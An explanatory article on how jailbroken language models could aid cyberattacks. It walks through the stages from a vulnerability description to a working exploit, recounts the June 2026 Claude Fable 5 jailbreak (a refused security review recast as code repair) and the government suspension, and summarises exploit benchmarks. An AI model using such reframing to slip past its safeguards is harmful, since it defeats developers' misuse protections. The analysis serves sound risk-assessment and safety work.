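# From vulnerability descriptions to working exploits: judging the cyber-misuse risk of jailbroken language models

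## Stages between a software flaw and a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security rules, for example by reading files they have no right to see or running their own programs on another person's computer. Using a flaw is a separate task from finding it and requires a working exploit, which is code that reliably turns the flaw into a security breach on a real target. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities and some of the work of exploiting them. Their developers try to keep attackers from getting that help.

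A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and they can also add safeguards outside it. A safety classifier, for instance, is a separate AI system that examines requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as risky. A jailbreak can succeed partially, so that the model points out flaws in a program but doesn't write code to exploit them. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 made how much to worry about partial success a practical question. The answer depends on the stages between a described flaw and an attack.

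Suppose a company publishes a free document viewer that office workers everywhere use to open email attachments. Documents can contain pictures, and the viewer's code for unpacking them is old and badly written.

### A suspected flaw

Someone reads the viewer's code, or has a tool scan it, and reports that the picture routine may write data outside the memory reserved for it. An attacker who has this report has only an unconfirmed claim. If another part of the viewer checks every picture first and the reader missed that check, the report is a false alarm.

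Strong models also raise false alarms. In May 2026, the maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program with over twenty billion installations, checked a report by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours, they concluded that only one was real (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The real vulnerability was rated "low" for severity. This was one scan of one heavily inspected program, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, also said the project had received many good reports from researchers who use AI.

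*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count, from an automated system run on 50 widely used open-source projects. The system flagged 17,574 candidate flaws, triggered 1,212 of them (about 7%), and for 510 showed an attacker gaining some new power over a deployed system. The researchers tuned the first step to miss as few flaws as possible and accepted many false alarms, so the 7% is not a general rate for suspected flaws. A failed demonstration also does not prove that a flaw is absent.

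### A confirmed flaw

A flaw counts as confirmed once someone who knows the code has checked it and agrees that the flaw exists and affects security. The attacker now has a reliable vulnerability description, which is text that says where the flaw is and what kind it is but includes no code to exploit it. For the viewer, it might read, "The picture routine in version 4 can write outside its memory."

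Confirmed flaws that become public usually receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) ID. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines this as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations, often the software's own suppliers, assign the IDs. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. But an ID is not evidence that anyone has an exploit. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, looked for public demonstrations of 234,982 CVE entries and found none for 78.9%. Some of that gap exists because many published demonstrations carry no CVE ID, or the wrong one.

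A known vulnerability is a flaw with a CVE ID or an official advisory, and the software's maintainers have usually issued a patch for it. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists and every user is exposed. Once a known vulnerability is patched, only users who have not updated are exposed, but the attacker can study the patch. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers routinely compare the code before and after a fix to work out what was wrong.

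A confirmed flaw can still be useless against a particular product. Suppliers have a standard list of reasons for this in CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency:

- the product does not contain the component at all;
- it contains the component, but without the faulty code;
- the faulty code is there but never runs;
- it runs, but an attacker cannot influence it;
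- built-in protections block every known way of attacking it.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, illustrates the third reason. Programs that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers were safe because they never ran the faulty code. A text-only edition of the invented viewer would also be safe if it shipped with the picture routine but never called it. CISA cautions that an attacker may be able to divert a program into code it would not normally run, and that the list deals with one flaw at a time, while many attackers chain several together.

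### A triggering input

Next the attacker makes a document that sets off the flaw and crashes the viewer. The description left open whether the faulty behaviour could be reached, and this file, called a triggering input, shows that it can. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, rank the evidence for a flaw by strength: a label only asserts that the flaw exists, a patch narrows down where it is, and an input that runs demonstrates that the faulty behaviour is reachable, at least in the environment where someone tested it.

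Reproducing a known vulnerability can be laborious even with instructions. Dang and colleagues asked eight participants to reproduce 150 known vulnerabilities from public reports, and they could reproduce only 42 (28%) directly. The two main causes of failure were incomplete reports and trouble setting up the right software environment. Combining several reports, and using a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors, raised the share to 78.7%. A model can therefore help at this stage without writing an exploit.

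A crash alone does not give the attacker control, and many crashes never lead to it. When the viewer crashes, an office worker loses a minute and opens it again. Crashing a server that thousands of people depend on is more serious and counts as an attack in itself. The usual automatic test compares how the program exits before and after the patch. *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that this does not show which flaw caused the exit or whether anyone could exploit it. In one of its tasks, involving the networking program Open vSwitch, the model Kimi concentrated on a route that ended in an assertion, a check that deliberately stops the program, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the intended memory flaw and completed an exploit.

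### Primitives and mitigations

To get from a crash to control, the attacker looks for primitives, which are limited capabilities gained from a flaw, such as reading memory that should be inaccessible. In the viewer, the attacker might learn to make one document that reveals a little of the program's memory and another that changes some of it. The attacker still has to combine these primitives into a working exploit.

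At this point, an attacker must get past mitigations, the standard defences that modern systems use to make flaws harder to exploit. One loads a program at a different place in memory each time, so that an attacker who can alter memory does not know which addresses to target. Another places a secret value next to sensitive data and stops the program if that value changes. A third, the sandbox, confines the program so that an attacker who takes it over still cannot reach the user's other files. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, has all three, which is why *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses it to grade progress from first reaching a flaw to gaining full control.

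Many real flaws never get past this stage. Shakevsky and colleagues give the example of a flaw that lets an attacker read one byte too many, which is hard to exploit on its own. The attacker may then need a second flaw, such as one in the sandbox. People do get past mitigations, though. The CVE Program treats exploit mitigations as inherently imperfect, and its rules advise against counting the mere ability to bypass one as a vulnerability.

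### A working exploit

The attacker now has a document that runs the attacker's code nearly every time someone opens it in an ordinary copy of the viewer with its defences on.

A working exploit must succeed against an ordinary copy of the program with its defences switched on, so code that takes over a program in the laboratory can still fall short. In early 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 search the Firefox browser for flaws. The company submitted 112 reports, and the work yielded 22 vulnerabilities. It then asked the model to exploit what it had found, ran the test several hundred times at a cost of about $4,000, and got exploits in two cases. Both worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, most importantly the sandbox. Stronger models have since done better.

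Shakevsky and colleagues make the same distinction. A *proof of vulnerability* shows in isolation that a program breaks a security property, while a *proof of exploitability* shows an attacker gaining a capability against a deployed system. Their 510 successes are proofs of exploitability, but they count crashing a service as a capability, so the number of working exploits in the stricter sense is probably lower. The share of triggered flaws that led to a proof of exploitability varied widely between projects, so these figures don't support a single conversion rate for all software. The share was 3 of 180 for the operating system FreeBSD, 65 of 190 for its close relative OpenBSD, and 49 of 56 for vLLM, which serves language models.

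Some flaws take almost no work to turn into a working attack. The stages of building primitives apply to flaws that corrupt memory, such as the picture flaw. Suppose the viewer's maker also runs a customer website with a fixed administrator password in its code. Anyone who reads a description that includes the password can log in, so the description is almost an exploit in itself. CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, part of a scheme for deciding which flaws to fix first, lets analysts treat a flaw as if a public demonstration already existed when there is a well-known method of exploiting that type of flaw.

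### An attack on an organisation

An exploit does no harm until someone uses it. To use the malicious document against a particular firm, the attacker has to know or guess that the firm runs an unpatched version of the viewer, get the file past the mail filter, and have an employee open it. The attacker then controls one employee's computer, but still has to reach whatever is worth stealing without the firm's security staff noticing. Any of these steps can fail even if the exploit works. A firewall that the attacker cannot change may be enough to protect a vulnerable service.

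Still, many attackers get past this last stage. According to industry reports that Shakevsky and colleagues cite, exploitable vulnerabilities are the most common way into organisations that suffer data breaches and the leading root cause of ransomware incidents. They add that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has shrunk from years to hours, leaving firms little time to install the patch.

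### Why defenders need the same material

Nearly everything an attacker collects along the way is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. The viewer's maker needs a description of the flaw in the picture routine to fix it, and customers need one to judge whether they are affected.

Triggering inputs matter to defenders because descriptions are often wrong. A file that crashes the viewer proves that the flaw is real, leads the developer to the faulty lines, and later shows whether the patch worked. Firefox's maintainers told Anthropic that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches made its reports trustworthy.

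Defenders need full exploits less often, mainly to decide how urgently to fix a flaw. Writing for Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, Brumley describes how security teams typically respond. If a flaw has only been shown to cause a crash, they ask for a fix but don't make it a high priority. They make it a high priority once someone can use the flaw to read and write memory freely, and advise patching immediately if someone demonstrates full control. A team that has seen only a crash may therefore delay fixing a dangerous flaw.

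An image viewer's developer and a thief could use identical words to ask a model to find the flaw in the viewer's image-handling code and produce a file that triggers it. This makes such requests hard for a safety classifier to sort. Blocking them all would deny the model's help to people who repair software.

### What "proof of concept" means

Security people use "proof of concept" for several of these stages. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues' test for AI agents, it means an input file that crashes the program before the patch but not after it. CERT/CC's scheme for ranking repairs, however, counts entries in public exploit collections, which include ready-made attack code, as typical public proofs of concept.

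Official scales have not consistently separated rough exploit code from code that works reliably. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* reproduces successive versions of one measure from CVSS, the standard system for scoring how severe a vulnerability is. Older versions separated "proof of concept", code that a skilled attacker might have to modify substantially, from "functional", code that works in most situations where the flaw exists. The current version drops "functional" and rates all public exploit code as "proof of concept" until someone reports an attack or a toolkit that makes attacks easier, when the rating changes to "attacked".

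Lee and Brumley complain that earlier tests of AI models made the opposite mistake and counted a crash as successful exploitation. The same confusion can affect arguments about a jailbreak. If a jailbroken model "produced a proof of concept" for the document viewer, one reader might picture a file that crashes the program, while another pictures a file that gives an attacker control of the computer. They may then argue about how dangerous the jailbreak is without having agreed on what the model wrote.

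## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

In June 2026 a disagreement of this kind reached the White House. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. The US government forced the model off the market, and for two and a half weeks officials, companies and security experts argued about how much harm its output could do.

### From release to return

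Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Much of the alarm that followed arose because Fable 5 could presumably do anything Mythos 5 could for a user who completely bypassed its safeguards.

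Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The statement also says that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that one of the testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days.

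Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), though only Amazon's findings are public in any detail. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. a caller then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it.

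The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. That was apparently the intention. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him on a call that evening that the order meant the model could not remain available.

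Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations that wanted Mythos 5 because he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

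### What the model produced

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from two parties who read it, Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic showed Moussouris the report privately and asked for her opinion. In mid-June, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it.

Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a plain request for a security review. The researchers got further when they recast the request as ordinary code repair, and then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. They put the same requests to Mythos and to Claude Opus, Anthropic's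 next most capable line of models.

Moussouris considered this the normal work of a defender, who has to find a bug, fix it and check the fix. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune that an attacker could therefore use the same process to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris went a little further in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) than in her own article, saying that someone could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code in a multistage process. She added that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

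Anthropic gave two different accounts of what the model produced. On 12 June it said that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique finding "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it did not mention exploit code. On 30 June it reported that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, had produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The later account is the fullest public statement of the model's output. It is also less flattering to Anthropic, which is a reason to believe it.

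The danger of the one demonstration is hard to judge because neither Anthropic nor Moussouris has said what the code did when it ran. A script that tests a repair may contain only an input that triggers the flaw. Code that demonstrates exploitation may also do no more than that, or it may give an attacker some real control over the program. Nobody has publicly claimed that the demonstration produced a working exploit. It is also unclear how much of the work the model did. Anthropic writes that the model produced the code, while Moussouris stresses the steps that people carried out by hand. They can both be right if the researchers had to coax the model through the job piece by piece.

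Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Fable's ability to create a "proof of concept" seemed to be what alarmed the White House (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). He said such code could be a blueprint for breaking into a system but also helps security teams, so it is unclear which meaning of the term applied here.

The choice of test code also limits what anyone can conclude. Known vulnerabilities have public descriptions, which may have been in a model's training data. Planted flaws avoid that problem but may be easier to spot than ones that a program's maintainers have overlooked for years. In both cases, the researchers knew beforehand that the code contained flaws. Stamos said that a user could not give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that Amazon was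 not claiming otherwise.

The experiment was modest and so was its output, which helps Anthropic. But an experiment this modest can't show how much the same technique would have gotten from Fable 5 on harder code.

### Anthropic's tests on other models

Anthropic's main reply was that the output was unremarkable. Its researchers gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration of exploitation, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

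If these results are right, someone who wanted this output did not need to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had already said in its 12 June statement that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. Moussouris's description gives this a little support from outside the company, since Amazon's researchers had included Opus in their experiment.

Still, readers cannot check Anthropic's results from its post, which omits the prompts, outputs and number of attempts and does not explain how the company decided that two demonstrations were the same. The wording could also describe two different tasks: finding a flaw, or demonstrating one that someone has already pointed out. A model that can do the second may be unable to do the first, and Anthropic names Haiku 4.5 only among the models that produced the demonstration.

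A larger problem is that the task was easy. A test that even the weakest model passes cannot distinguish weak models from strong ones. Anthropic's results are good evidence that the output in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already get, but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a user could have tried it on other programs.

### The government's reasons

The fullest early defense of the administration came from David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model,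 Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks disputed that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything other than serious.

An administration official gave Axios a related reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this reasoning, it hardly matters that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, because Kimi does not have Mythos behind its safeguards as Fable 5 does.

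The best objection to Anthropic's tests is that a safety failure can be worrying even when it does little harm. Thezvi, who thought the government's action absurd, compared this to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers. He accepted the logic for other safety failures but denied that anything had escaped in this one, since Fable had simply fixed code on request. He also proposed a test, using valuable, unpatched code in which Mythos has found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the code using Fable and the reported technique, while others would attack it using the weaker models. If the first group did better, that would show the jailbreak gives real help. Neither Anthropic nor the government has reported an experiment like this.

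Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that it believed the technique had got only requests of this kind past them. Anthropic may well be right, but it built the safeguards, and no published test has measured the technique's limits. Anthropic added that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

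The government also pointed to CAISI in defending the order. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, denied that the order was based on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he identified CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments. This need not be a contradiction, because a strong safeguard may still be too weak for the capabilities it guards. But Kessler did not say what the evaluation had found. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to.

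The directive, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, explains little. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

Some reports suggested a more urgent motive. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the story to a separate incident some weeks earlier. Evidence that a hostile group had used the technique successfully would greatly change the assessment, but none has appeared.

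### Amazon's position

Amazon said little while the controls were in force. A spokesperson told several outlets that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Politico's source said the government had asked for feedback on the model, while a White House official told Wired that Amazon runs such tests regularly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to officials himself. According to a Reuters source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), he was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

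On the day the government lifted the controls, Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, welcomed Fable's return in a longer statement, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. In her view, the repaired version offers much stronger reasoning without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities. She did not describe the report, say how serious the jailbreak had been, or endorse or dispute Anthropic's tests on other models.

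In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Herzog wrote that AWS, Anthropic and their partners agree that the guardrails' most important objective is to keep adversaries from gaining "the ability to do deep vulnerability research", which means searching for flaws. By this standard, a jailbreak could be serious if the model found flaws that were hard to find, even if it wrote no exploit code. It is unclear whether Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do such deep research, but what Moussouris and Anthropic describe sounds much shallower.

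### Who has an interest

Almost everyone who has described the evidence has a stake in how people read it. Anthropic wanted its best product back on sale and had confidentially filed to go public. It was also fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours tighter AI rules, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes.

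Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to a Financial Times report that thezvi quotes, and it sells access to Claude models through its cloud service. It stood to lose money when Fable 5 went offline, so a wish to damage Anthropic is not an obvious explanation for Amazon's report. The same financial interest gave it just as much reason to be gracious once the model came back.

Moussouris is the closest to an outside witness, but Anthropic chose her. She also already had a firm view of export controls. She had spent years helping to renegotiate an international agreement whose controls on "intrusion software" had inadvertently covered defensive work, and she thought the Fable order repeated the mistake. Some officials distrusted her because of her politics. Kahn cites an Axios story in which a source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics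 have no bearing on what Amazon's researchers did, and nobody who has read their report has publicly contradicted her description of it.

CNAS, which had no evident part in the dispute, wrote on 26 June that the exact severity of the jailbreak remained contested. Anthropic published its tests four days later. The tests narrowed the disagreement about the model's output but left the disagreement about the safeguards largely unchanged.

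### Two arguments for low risk

Anthropic and its supporters gave a mixture of reasons for thinking the jailbreak minor. Put together and stated in full, the case has four premises:

1. A description of a vulnerability is not an attack.
2. The work that remains is long and needs rare skill.
3. The attacker cannot get that work done cheaply elsewhere.
4. The attacker could have got the same description without the jailbreak.

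Premises 1 to 3 form an argument from distance. The jailbroken model does only part of an attacker's work, the rest is hard, and there is no easy way to get help with it, so few of the people who obtain a description will end up with an attack. The argument needs all three premises. If the jailbreak yields a description of the picture flaw in the document viewer, turning it into a working exploit might take an expert weeks, which satisfies premise 2. But if the attacker can paste the description into another model and get the exploit by the evening, premise 3 fails, and the difficulty of the work no longer prevents the attack.

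Premise 4 is a separate argument, from availability, and doesn't depend on how close the model's output is to a working attack. If a jailbroken model writes a complete exploit for the viewer, but the same exploit is already in a public collection, the jailbreak has given the attacker almost nothing. If the model instead describes a flaw in the viewer that no other tool or person could have found, the argument from availability fails, and only the distance between that description and a working attack protects the office workers who use the viewer.

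The arguments from distance and from availability reach the same verdict but rest on different evidence. The argument from distance depends on how much time, skill and money it takes to turn descriptions into exploits, while the argument from availability depends on how the jailbroken model's output compares with what attackers can get from other sources. As freely available models get better at finding flaws, the argument from availability gets stronger, but the argument from distance gets weaker as those models get better at writing exploits.

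Anthropic relied mostly on availability, and its tests are the best evidence for premise 4 in this case. They are stronger evidence for the planted flaws than for the known ones, because premise 4 was already true of the known ones before anyone ran a test. Showing that the premise holds for the jailbreak as a whole would require evidence about flaws that nobody has yet described.

Stamos gave a version of the argument from distance when he told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains. Moussouris's remarks about manual steps suggest a similar argument. The one demonstration of exploitation is a problem for this argument, because the model had gone beyond a description and premise 1 no longer applied. Moussouris's main claim was that defenders need models that can find, fix and test. That is a reason to accept some risk in return for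 a benefit, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, because it would hold even if the risk were high.

The experts' open letter shows the tension between the two arguments. Stamos organised it, and SC Media reports that the group sent it to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director on Sunday, 14 June. More than 40 people had signed by that evening and about 100 by the next day, including security staff at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good". They made the argument from availability, that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the Chinese Kimi 2.7 could also do what had caused the alarm. Most signatories had not read Amazon's report, so they were describing what such models can do in general, which many of them were well placed to know.

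They went further in the letter, writing that AI had been "generating working exploits at superhuman levels since last year". This strongly supports their point about availability, since it makes Fable 5 one capable tool among many, but it also comes close to denying premises 2 and 3. If other models write working exploits better than people do, turning a description of a flaw into an exploit no longer requires a rare human skill, and an attacker with a good description can give it to one of those models. A reader who accepts the whole letter can still call the Fable jailbreak low risk, but not on the ground that finding a flaw is far from being able to exploit it.

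Stamos's remark about attack chains offers a partial way to reconcile the two statements. Both would be true if other models could write exploits for single flaws, while only Mythos could string several together and carry out an attack from start to finish. But the gap that protects people would then begin after the working exploit, much later than the argument supposed, and an attacker who finds an unpatched server may need only one exploit to get in.

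## How much work remains after a flaw is found

The argument from distance holds that a description of a flaw is not an attack (premise 1), and that turning it into one takes long work and rare skill (premise 2). Researchers can test both premises by giving known flaws to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, and recording how far the agents get, as several groups have done. A low success rate supports the argument, while a high one suggests that the work no longer needs a rare human skill, at least for an attacker with access to a capable enough agent.

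No single test covers all the work from vulnerability description to working exploit on a broad range of software. CyberGym starts with a description and ends with an input that triggers the flaw. ExploitGym starts with such an input and ends with code execution, meaning that the attacker's own instructions run on the target. ExploitBench covers both stages, but only for one heavily defended program.

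### From a description to a triggering input

Wang and colleagues built CyberGym from 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects. In the main test, an agent gets the program's source code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw's type, cause and rough location. It writes an input, runs the program on it, looks at the result and tries again. It succeeds if the input crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. Both versions contain extra checks that stop the program at the first memory error, so an input can pass the test even if an ordinary copy would have kept running.

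Wang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of the vulnerabilities with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% without extended reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with the models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, no longer includes CyberGym because models' scores had come too close to the maximum to tell the models apart. Given a good description of a memory flaw in open-source code, a strong model can usually produce an input that triggers the flaw, so the difficulty of this step provides very little protection.

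The description has to be good, though. Wang and colleagues excluded flaws whose descriptions were too vague, and every flaw they kept was real. An attacker who relies on a jailbroken model can't be sure that its descriptions are clear enough or that the flaws exist, and may have to sort real flaws from false alarms, as curl's maintainers did with Mythos's report.

A high score at this stage is also weak evidence of ability at the next one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that saturated tests made this hard to see in spring 2026. Newer tests made the gap visible.

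### From a flaw to control of a browser engine

For ExploitBench, one of those newer tests, Lee and Brumley chose 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of them, so professionals spend serious time on them. The agent gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and the usual debugging tools. V8's mitigations stay on. Each attempt lasts at most 300 turns, and each turn consists of one round of reasoning and one action.

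Lee and Brumley divide the path to a full exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The tiers are, in order, running the flawed code, triggering the flaw, building primitives inside V8's sandbox, building primitives that reach beyond the sandbox, and taking control of the program. Ordinary software tests for each capability, without an AI judge. To test whether an agent can read memory, for example, the software hides a random number there and checks whether the agent's code returns it. It repeats each test three times with the memory arranged differently, and the agent's code must pass every time. The 429 submissions in which agents had hard-coded a memory address earned no credit, because the address would have worked at most once.

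The table gives the number of the 41 flaws on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts. All nine models except Mythos Preview were on general release.

| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives beyond it | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
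| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could run the flawed code for nearly every flaw, which is easy when the patch shows where that code is. The number of flaws the models triggered ranged from 37 for Mythos Preview down to 5 for Haiku 4.5, which doesn't support Lee and Brumley's claim that triggering is also routine. Some of the low counts may understate the models' success, because flaws in V8's compiler often make it produce wrong code without crashing, and the checks can miss that.

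Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws (44%). In a further set of runs, the testing software prompted models to continue if they stopped early and to wrap up if they were running out of turns, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 16. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) combine the two sets in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* and report success on 21 of 41 (51%). Hardly any other model reached code execution. Lee and Brumley report one success by GPT-5.5, working inside OpenAI's own coding tool. A week later, Cheng and colleagues counted two successes by the only other model on the public scoreboard to have reached code execution.

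The weaker models triggered some flaws but rarely built anything from them. The better public models built primitives but stopped at V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview's largest drop also came there, from 35 flaws to 21, but once past the sandbox it nearly always finished. When it succeeded, it had its first primitives within about 40 turns and reached code execution between turns 110 and 200, so most of the work came after the first primitives.

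More turns would probably not have helped the other models. Lee and Brumley note that failed attempts ended with widely varying amounts of the budget left, which suggests that the models didn't know how to continue. They also describe cases in which experienced exploit developers had expected Mythos Preview to get much less far than it did. Premise 2 is about the rare skill these developers have, so their misjudgments are a reason to be careful with expert intuition about it.

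In May 2026, the premise held for this target if the attacker had a public model, but failed for about half the flaws if the attacker had Mythos Preview.

### Across a wider range of software

V8 is only one program, and it is an unusually hard target. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CyberGym with the same lead author, tested agents on 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

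An ExploitGym agent starts further along than a CyberGym agent, because it gets an input that triggers the flaw as well as the description and source code, though not the patch. The researchers place a secret on the target where the agent can read it only by running code with privileges it should not have. If the agent submits the right secret, an AI judge checks the record of the attempt to see whether the agent used the intended flaw or got the secret another way. Of two AI judges tested on 58 attempts that human experts had already labelled, one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

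In the main experiment, each agent had two hours and one attempt per flaw, with the mitigations under study switched off. The researchers then reran each agent's successes with standard mitigations on.

| Model | Exploited, mitigations off | Share of 898 | Exploited again, mitigations on | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | 45 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 | 2.3% |
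| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 | 0% |

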